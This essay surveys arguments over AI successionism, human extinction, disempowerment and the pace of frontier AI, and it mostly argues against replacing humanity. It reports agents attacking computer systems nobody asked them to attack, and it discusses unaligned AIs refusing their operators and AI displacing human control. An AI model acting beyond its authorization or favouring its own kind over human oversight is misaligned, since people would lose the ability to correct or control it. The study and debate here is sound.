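Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe.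 He said that humanity carries it like a torch, but that if AI could carry it much further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, perhaps we should let it.

The audience applauded loudly. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said he wanted humans to merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher from one of the big AI companies didn't mind if no humans survived. He said AIs had learned from human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on.

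Vox concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view. The guest list shows that some people at leading companies are interested enough in the idea to spend an evening on it, but not how many of their colleagues agree. One guest, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that they were probably in the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him, which suggests that successionism is still rare.

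### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

The most careful defence comes from a philosopher. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017, argues roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to leave out many human defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
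3. Such creatures could have much better lives than ours while using fewer resources.
4. Resources are limited, so whatever supports humans can't support these creatures.
5. If we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
6. So once we can create such creatures, we should engineer our own extinction and leave them the resources.

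Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways to replace humanity. He thinks humanity could dwindle as each generation had fewer children, but he wouldn't stop anyone from having them. He leaves open whether replacing ourselves is a duty or only "the good and decent thing" to do.

He defends the fifth premise by comparing it with a principle that most people accept, that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate. As in Parfit's Depletion case, no particular person would be worse off, so it must be wrong because we should avoid lower levels of wellbeing when higher ones are available. That reason seems to count equally in favour of raising wellbeing. He adds that most large policies both help and harm the future, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

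Someone might prefer to improve humans instead. Shiller replies that our bodies didn't evolve to be easy to repair, so it will probably be easier to start again, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of land and food. Another objection is that struggle and imperfection make lives better. Shiller accepts that they may, but replies that it would be remarkable if humans had exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could give their creations whatever limitations were good for them. The first reply is the reversal test again, and it works well here because few people think they would benefit from a slightly higher risk of cancer.

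His reply about diversity weakens his own conclusion. He says that if it is valuable for the human species to exist, we could keep a token number of people in small communities. If these people used 1 percent of the Earth's resources, removing them would increase the resources available to the artificial population by only about 1 percent, and by much less if that population could also use the rest of the solar system. The argument therefore supports creating artificial creatures much more strongly than it supports ending humanity.

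Shiller allows that readers who find the conclusion absurd may take the argument as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. He thinks they could deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have created them, find something valuable in humans that nothing else could replace, or deny that we owe much to future generations.

### The process of dying out and the state afterwards

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes between the process of going extinct, which could involve eight billion violent deaths or none, and the state of being extinct that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short, but philosophers disagree about whether the state itself is bad.

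On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. On a further-loss view, being extinct is also bad because of what will never exist, such as future happiness, art or a completed science. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than carrying on, though most of them condemn killing people to bring it about.

| | An AI kills everyone | Everyone freely decides not to have children |
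|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad, if nobody suffers |
| Further-loss view | Terrible, and worse still because of what will never exist | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist view | The deaths are terrible, but the state afterwards is an improvement | Better than carrying on |

The further-loss view can make the deaths look like a small part of the disaster. Derek Parfit thought the difference between 99 percent and 100 percent of people dying was far greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent dying, because only the death of everyone ends humanity's future. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted ten million years at a constant population. Torres holds an equivalence view, but stresses that a violent extinction would be worse than anyone can imagine.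 The last people would also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters don't, because nobody could comfort them by saying that humanity would go on.

Successionists combine two of these positions. Faggella would presumably think an empty universe a catastrophe, because nobody would be left to carry on after us, but he doesn't think that about a universe that merely lacks humans. An equivalence theorist wouldn't object to Shiller's gentle version if nobody suffered, but might see little reason for it, since creatures who never came to exist wouldn't miss anything.

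Two people who both say we must prevent human extinction may want quite different futures, because they may define "human" differently. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include descendants of comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. By Bostrom's definition, an intelligent machine that killed every person on Earth and then lived on would not have ended humanity.

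### Whether the successors would be conscious

If artificial successors felt nothing, they could not carry on what is valuable in human life. Shiller mostly assumes that they would be conscious, but he gives a short argument for it. If artificial parts can do everything that neurons do, people should be able to build creatures that act just as we do, and we would then be under considerable pressure to think that they have experiences too. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, adds that we never directly observe anyone else's consciousness but infer it from what they do, and that we could do the same with machines.

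We have better evidence that other people have feelings than that a language model does. Other people have the same kind of brain as we do and came about in the same way, so we don't have to judge by their behaviour alone. A language model learns to talk about feelings from the writing of people who have them, and would probably do so whether or not it felt anything. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete us would be at least as conscious as we are, but worries that only a few ways of processing information may involve consciousness.

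The argument for replacement can hold even if we are unsure whether artificial minds would be conscious. Suppose they have a 70 percent chance of being conscious, and would get three times as much wellbeing as humans from the same resources if they were. Their expected wellbeing is then 0.7 × 3, or 2.1 times ours. But there is a 30 percent chance that replacing everyone would leave a universe of machines in which nothing mattered to anyone, and nobody would be left to discover the mistake. Another reason to avoid human extinction, then, is that keeping some humans would greatly reduce the damage from such a mistake while giving up very little expected wellbeing.

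### The people who are already here

A wonderful future for machines wouldn't make it acceptable to murder anyone. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and have hopes and dreams, but almost everyone would want to fight them off. Alexander thinks this is because people have rights to life, liberty and property. He also thinks aliens who would violate those rights aren't as superior as they believe.

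Shiller can agree, since he wants extinction to be voluntary. But that condition makes extinction very unlikely. Suppose 99 percent of people accepted his argument and stopped having children, while the other 1 percent had enough to replace themselves. After a century or so, about 80 million humans would remain, and their numbers could grow again. Only force or deception could remove them. So anyone who takes the rights of living people seriously should expect humans and artificial minds to share the future, even if the case for replacement is otherwise sound.

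Sutton's comparison with children also looks weaker here. Most parents wouldn't want a button to turn off a disobedient child, but they would want some way to stop an adult child who was about to kill the rest of the family.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital minds. Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. The charge is that favouring humans is like favouring one's own race. Shiller similarly warns that our attachment to our own species resembles well-known biases about sex and race.

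Bernard Williams rejected this comparison with racism in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant, so people who favour humans needn't be making a mistake about how much we matter to the universe. He also thought that "it's a human being" works as a reason by itself. Racists, by contrast, seldom said only that someone was white, and usually relied on false claims about other races. Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who concluded that the world would be better without us. If a human were inclined to agree with them, he thought, the only question left would be which side that person was on.

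But a slaveholder could have asked the same question. Some racists probably did treat race itself as a reason. Most people now accept loyalty to one's species and not to one's race, but that doesn't explain what makes loyalty to species right. Williams's view is more convincing as a claim about what loyalty permits. Parents may spend their savings on their own child instead of a needier stranger, but they may not take the stranger's food. Similarly, loyalty could permit humans to refuse to make way for artificial minds without permitting humans to enslave or torture them.

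That is enough to answer Shiller, because someone can agree that a world of happy artificial creatures would be impersonally better and still refuse to give up humanity for it, as Robert Adams said he would. Nebel's reason for preserving things worth caring about also supports refusing. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, but that example involves killing, so it offers less support for objections to a peaceful replacement.

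### What a good successor would be like

Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he could imagine accepting AIs as successors, but he would want them to be conscious, to be distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and to care about art, science and philosophy. He doubts that AIs would develop all of these traits by default. Even a paperclip maximizer would study physics to make better paperclips, but it would have no use for music, which may be an accidental product of how human brains developed.

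The condition about individuals needs more defence than he gives it, because on the total view one enormous happy mind could be as good as a billion small ones. But friendship and love require at least two people, so anyone who counts them as part of a good world has a reason to accept the condition.

Others hope humans can merge with AI instead of being replaced by it. Alexander thinks this won't happen by default. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects a merged mind to fall behind in the same way, and points out that rewiring every part of a brain might leave little of the original person.

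AIs might also be worthy successors without sharing our exact values. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who notes that many people feel strongly that we should be glad for the AIs that come after us, whatever they do. Christiano doesn't share this intuition, which he thinks comes from comparing AIs with our children, when we could just as well compare them with the corporations we create. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe pursuing some strange equivalent of profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be good. He also warns against relying on sympathy, because people may sympathize with a machine whose makers designed it to be lovable.

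Christiano calls an AI "aligned" if it tries to do what its operators want. An unaligned AI could still have good values, just as a decent person may refuse an order. His clearest example of a good successor is a civilisation that evolved inside a computer simulation much as ours did on Earth. He suggests we might have reason to hand the universe to such beings, because if civilisations in our position generally did so, each would have some chance of benefiting from others' generosity. A critic could reply that we would trust them only because we expected their values to be close to ours. And if every civilisation passed control to the next, the result would still depend on the values of whoever finally kept it.

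*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that many people expect such AIs to create little value because they picture a paperclip maximizer, and that this stereotype may mislead them. This is a fair criticism, since AIs that learn from human writing are unlikely to have random values. But even corporations, which people created and still partly run, can pursue a goal that nobody thinks worthwhile in itself.

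### Whether artificial heirs could carry on present projects

Replacement could also affect the value of what people do today. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine living a full life while knowing that everyone else will die in a disaster 30 days after our own death. He thinks many projects would seem much less worthwhile. A cancer researcher whose work would take decades might see no point in continuing, even though the disaster would not shorten her life.

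Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He thinks despair would still be widespread, even though nobody would be losing loved ones early. If he is right, much of what we do depends on there being people after us, including strangers. He calls these later lives the "afterlife", in a non-religious sense.

Shiller proposes worldwide voluntary infertility. His principle applies only if living people would sacrifice comparatively little, and they might sacrifice a great deal if the last few generations couldn't see the point of their work. He replies that these generations would have the company of each other and of their artificial progeny. This would help only if the progeny did for people's projects what human descendants now do.

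Danaher thinks they could. His argument has four premises:

1. The lives that continue after ours are an important source of meaning in our own.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to sustain whatever gives our lives meaning.
3. What matters about these later lives is not shared genes but similar values, interests and ways of thinking.
4. Artificial offspring could have these, and would be less vulnerable to disease and other disasters than humans are.
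5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

The third premise is plausible, because people in the infertility case grieve the loss of strangers' children as well as their own. One objection to the fourth is that our bodies shape our values, so beings with different bodies would care about different things. Danaher answers that we could give them bodies that interact with the world much as ours do. He adds that pursuing knowledge, creating art and relieving suffering don't seem to depend on biology.

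This is more convincing for knowledge than for medicine. One of his own examples of a project that would lose meaning without future people is the search for a cure for cancer, but artificial heirs who never got cancer wouldn't need a cure. They also wouldn't need recipes, midwifery or much of the advice about growing old. They could finish a mathematical proof and perhaps enjoy a symphony, so they would sustain some projects but not others. Danaher also allows for creating them alongside human children, in which case nobody would have to give up the projects that only humans can continue.

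Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, agrees that we should hope for humanity to survive, but doubts Scheffler's account of what this hope reveals. Scheffler thinks it shows that we value more than experiences, that we don't judge everything by its total consequences, that valuing a thing involves wanting to preserve it, and that we want a personal connection with the future. Cholbi argues that someone who rejected all four ideas could still share the hope, because they could dread what the last generation would go through and think that a longer human future would contain more good experiences overall. He also denies that valuing something always involves wanting to preserve it, since childhood is valuable but it would be a mistake to want to remain a child forever.

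His criticism bears on what kind of successors we should hope for. If we want successors because more good experiences are better, any conscious beings with good lives would do, even if they had never heard of us. But such beings would be little comfort if we want successors to look after what we care about. People probably want successors for both reasons. In the infertility case, suppose someone announced that a planet of happy aliens would flourish for a billion years after the last human died. Most people would be glad for the aliens but still feel that something had gone badly wrong, which suggests that Scheffler's reasons partly explain why people want successors.

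### Why the view appeals to people who build AI

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) asks why successionism might spread, regardless of whether it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but also want to think of themselves as good. Ordinary people may grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, and many have learned to expect technological progress to make life better. A story in which building AI is heroic, history is on the builders' side and the future will be good relieves all of this discomfort.

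Kulveit thinks the story draws on existing ideas. Some make humans seem less worth keeping, as when Faggella complains about a future of "dumb apes forever". Others, such as the idea that the successor is our child, raise its status, and still others make the outcome seem like fate. Part of Kulveit's remedy is for people to notice when an idea is suspiciously comforting.

This account is plausible but includes no measurements. A survey could test it by checking whether successionism is more common among people who build AI and feel guilty about it than among equally well-informed people who don't.

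Even if the survey confirmed that people believe successionism because it comforts them, successionism could still be true. Someone who believes her plane will land safely because she can't bear to think otherwise is almost always right. Fear of death and pride in our species also give people motives to reject successionism, so the same method could be used against its opponents. One commenter objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a similar post about the AI safety movement.

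Kulveit offers some direct counterarguments in an appendix, including that humans could become much wiser before deciding whether to hand over the world, and that most people want their own children to inherit it. He also warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy, since some people have already become emotionally dependent on a chatbot and campaigned for its rights.

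The account of how successionism spreads is most useful for judging testimony. If people at AI companies would find the view attractive whether or not it was true, the fact that some of them believe it is very weak evidence for it. But Shiller's argument doesn't rely on their testimony, so anyone who rejects the argument still has to say which premise is false or why the conclusion doesn't follow.

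## Consent, speed and the chance to turn back

Shiller would accept artificial minds replacing humanity only if people freely stopped having children. The agricultural and industrial revolutions happened without that kind of consent. A change can make the world better and still wrong the people it ruins, so we need to ask separately whether the transition is acceptable. That depends largely on whom the change harms, whether they agreed to it, and whether anyone can undo it.

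### Paying the losers

Economists use two tests for whether a change is an improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still come out ahead, whether or not they do so. Suppose a container port in the fishing village's harbour would be worth 10 million dollars to its owners, and the families would need 4 million to be as well off as before. The port is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement even if the owners pay nothing and the families bear the whole loss. It is a Pareto improvement only if the owners pay the families the 4 million.

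Almost no transformation could pass the Pareto test. A society that allowed only Pareto improvements would have given every slaveholder a veto over abolition. The Kaldor-Hicks test is much easier to pass, and the industrial revolution probably passed it, but nobody compensated the handloom weavers for what they lost.

The Kaldor-Hicks test can also favour whichever world already exists. If the families would want 12 million to give up the village, the port fails the test. But if the port were already there and the families had to buy out the owners, they might be able to raise only 1 million, so closing the port would fail too. The result depends on who owns the harbour at the start, and the test can give less weight to poor people who care a great deal than to rich people who care a little.

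Some families might refuse to name any price, because once nobody fishes, no sum can give a skipper back a crew who depend on him. Their refusal doesn't prove that no sum would be enough, since people often leave places they love for better wages. Money also helps people pay the rent even when it can't replace what they lost, so an irreplaceable loss doesn't excuse those who gain from the change from paying compensation.

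### Who can agree for everybody

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The surgery comparison fairly represents the odds, but it leaves out consent. A heart patient can refuse the operation, whereas a launch would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had said no.

People could also reasonably want different launch dates, even if they all agreed about the risks. Bostrom points out that those who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch, other things equal, because they have less to lose if it goes badly. Young and healthy people have more reason to wait.

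Governments agree to many things on their citizens' behalf, but each speaks for only one country. A majority vote also seems insufficient when the change would end a minority's way of life, since other Americans could have outvoted the Crow in any election. Future people can't vote, and voters may be unable to know what living in a new world would be like. Perhaps people can meaningfully agree only to a process in which change comes in steps and they can stop it.

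Companies currently make most of the decisions about advanced AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that the company calling most prominently for restraint is also winning the race. Many Americans seem to share his doubt. In a September 2026 CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, people tended not to trust AI companies to manage the technology responsibly by themselves (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and they generally preferred to slow it down. Yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and it can do that while slowing down only if China slows down too.

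Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64 percent called the speed of AI development "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. People under 30 were more worried than people over 60, which fits Bostrom's reasoning, though they may have been thinking about jobs rather than how long they would live. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

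These polls show that Americans don't simply endorse the current pace, but Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's population. Someone can also answer "too fast" whether they welcome the eventual result or dread it. A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that over 50,000 people signed it.

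### What waiting is worth

Suppose a society can make an irreversible change that has a 70 percent chance of being good, worth +100, and a 30 percent chance of being bad, worth −200. It can act now, or it can lose 5 by waiting and learn whether the change would be good or bad.

| | If the change is good | If the change is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | +100 | −200 | +10 |
| Wait, then decide | +95 | −5 | +65 |

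Waiting is worth so much more because a society can refuse the change if it learns that the change is bad. If people could undo a bad change with a total loss of 20, acting now would be worth 64, almost as much as waiting. So the case for delay depends mostly on whether people can undo the change.

The worst irreversible outcome, short of extinction, is probably lock-in, in which later people can't change a state of affairs or a set of values. A dictator whose police were loyal machines might achieve this, because nobody could persuade the police to change sides. A permanent ban on new technology could also lock in the present, including its diseases. A change that is reversible in principle can still last if everyone who remembers how to live the old way has died and nobody else wants to learn.

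One objection to waiting is that the society may learn nothing from it. Suppose the delay has a probability *q* of revealing whether the change is good, and that otherwise the society goes ahead. Waiting is then worth 5 + 60*q*, which is more than 10 whenever *q* is above one in twelve. A small chance of learning the answer therefore justifies waiting, so long as little is lost by the delay. But if each year of waiting loses 5, a society that needs twelve years to find the answer gains nothing by waiting, even if it is certain to find it.

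The delay may do irreversible harm too, because people would die in the meantime of conditions that a transformed world could cure. Suppose superintelligence would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. About 62 million people, or roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive, would then die because of a year's delay. Counting only the lives of people alive now, that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Researchers could easily achieve that reduction if they know how to use the year, but not if they learn nothing.

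The best time to wait may be after a sufficiently capable system exists but before it is launched, so Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his model, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, a long wait achieves little. He expects the most rapid progress just after the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. This burst might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still useful work.

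Bostrom also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its chance of causing catastrophe. If the risk stayed fixed, a system with an 80 percent risk would pass three tests less than 1 percent of the time. A system with a 20 percent risk would pass them about half the time, and one with a 10 percent risk about 73 percent of the time. Such tests can weed out terrible systems, but they are poor at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Bostrom concludes that developers should base the launch date on the results instead of fixing it in advance. He warns that testing is useful only if those in charge are willing to act on the results.

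Pausing before the launch would mainly help people learn whether they would survive. Only people who had lived with the change for years could tell whether life was good once nobody needed their work, which is a reason to introduce the technology slowly instead.

### Losing influence without anyone choosing it

Consent and waiting both assume that somebody makes a decision. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without one. Their reasoning is roughly:

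1. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well, but not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people will have less influence of both kinds.
4. AI will also be more effective at pursuing whatever these systems already reward, including things that are bad for people.
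5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. So people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

In the United States, workers' pay is about 60 percent of national output and consumer spending about 70 percent. Shops sell coffee because people want it and have wages to spend on it. If AI did the work, wages would shrink unless someone redistributed the profits. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make the machines more necessary.

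Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights. Culture has depended on people too, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it used to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief. A harmless early example of this kind of persistence is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users wrote about it online, later models learned from what they wrote, and some of those models now adopt the same personality with little prompting.

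Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might live comfortably on a basic income while having less and less say in what the economy is for. In the absolute case, machines would outbid them for land and energy, and they would struggle to meet basic needs. A basic income could replace lost wages but not lost influence, and people without influence might be unable to protect that income.

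This could happen even if every step were voluntary. Suppose each of a thousand firms replaces its managers with AI because its rivals are doing so, although all of them would prefer that none did. The firms would have chosen freely and still produced a result that nobody agreed to. Washing at the village fountain ended in the same way, though much less was at stake.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment*, and a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. The assumption is a real weakness. If most workers lost their wages, companies might lose the customers who pay for new AI, or angry voters might shut down the data centres. But either would have to happen while people still had enough money or votes to matter.

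Another objection is that people can keep influence after they stop being useful, since politicians court pensioners, who do little paid work. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and no country has had an electorate in which almost nobody's work was needed. Loyal AI advisers might warn people in time. A warning would help with surprises, but less with competition, since a firm can see where competition leads and still be unable to stop competing. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this loss of influence, so their argument is better evidence that the danger deserves study than that it will happen.

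### Keeping old goods within a new world

If some people can keep the old way of life, the rest may not have to choose between the two worlds. The Amish, who number about 400,000 in North America, are the best-known example. Their congregations decide which technologies to accept, partly by asking how each would affect the community. Many forbid members to own cars but let them ride in other people's. Amish families generally don't buy commercial insurance, so when a barn burns down they need their neighbours to help rebuild it. A community's rules can therefore keep its members useful to one another, even when machines and companies outside it could do the job.

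The arrangement depends on outsiders' tolerance. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and a different court might have refused. Protecting a community in this way can also conflict with individual consent. Most young Amish people choose to join the church, but leaving may be hard for those with only eight years of schooling.

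Kulveit and colleagues make a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the countries around them. A protected community might likewise have a flourishing culture but no say in whether its protection continued. It would need secure rights to its land and a way to enforce them. Not every way of life would fit inside such a community, since a concert violinist needs orchestras, schools and a large audience. Still, a few of these communities would cost little and keep old skills alive, making it easier for others to turn back.

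William MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a long reflection. Once humanity was reasonably safe from extinction, it would spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what is good before doing anything it couldn't undo. Medicine could continue to improve meanwhile, so the objection about curable deaths is weaker here. But somebody would have to stop everyone else from taking irreversible steps, and whoever had that much power could use it to make their own values permanent. The long reflection would also begin after most of the technological upheaval, so it would do less to protect fishing villages than to protect the distant future.

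MacAskill's viatopia, which Forethought calls a "waystation", is less demanding because it doesn't require everyone to stop and reflect. He thinks people need a positive aim, or markets and rivalry between countries will determine what follows superintelligence. That seems right, but the idea needs more detail before it can guide anyone, since two rival governments could both claim to be building a viatopia. They would have to agree on which decisions must stay open.

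A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubts that the public cares enough to slow down for this purpose. The American polls show plenty of support for slowing down, but they don't show that people want the time for moral philosophy. Another reader suggests that society should always treat its answers as provisional. That would prevent lock-in, but a society that postponed every irreversible step forever would continue to suffer the losses that come from waiting and never get the +100.

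### The 2026 dispute over pace

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the tools ready for later and weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the difficulty they had in mind, which is that no company can risk slowing down alone, even if all would be safer slowing down together.

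In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when studying AI to learn about these dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. This agrees with Bostrom's view that people learn most from a delay when the dangerous systems are close.

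Amodei also feels the case for speed, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Haggstrom is 58, so he might expect to benefit from an early launch, but he finds arguments for racing ahead, such as Bostrom's, abhorrent in present circumstances.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, an independent AI evaluator, found from Anthropic's internal data that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

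On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including outside testing and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. It still rejected a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though smaller research projects continued. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

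Anthropic also waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on its successors. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest he would impose on everyone. This is to be expected if competition keeps any one company from slowing down much by itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. It also quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down.

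Others think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to lead the industry on safety also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

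If slowing down by a year or two would reduce the risk as much as Amodei believes, it is worth doing even on a generous estimate of the lives that faster progress could save. It is less certain that a slowdown would last. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could lose its lead if it alone delayed by a year or two. A long slowdown therefore probably needs China's agreement, and inspectors inside the companies would help each side trust the other.

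Amodei hopes extra time would also allow public debate, because society should have a say in how people use AI. But his five principles concern whether AI is safe, not how quickly it may end the work people have built their lives around. A year or two might be long enough to test a dangerous model, but a 50-year-old skipper would need the change to take decades.
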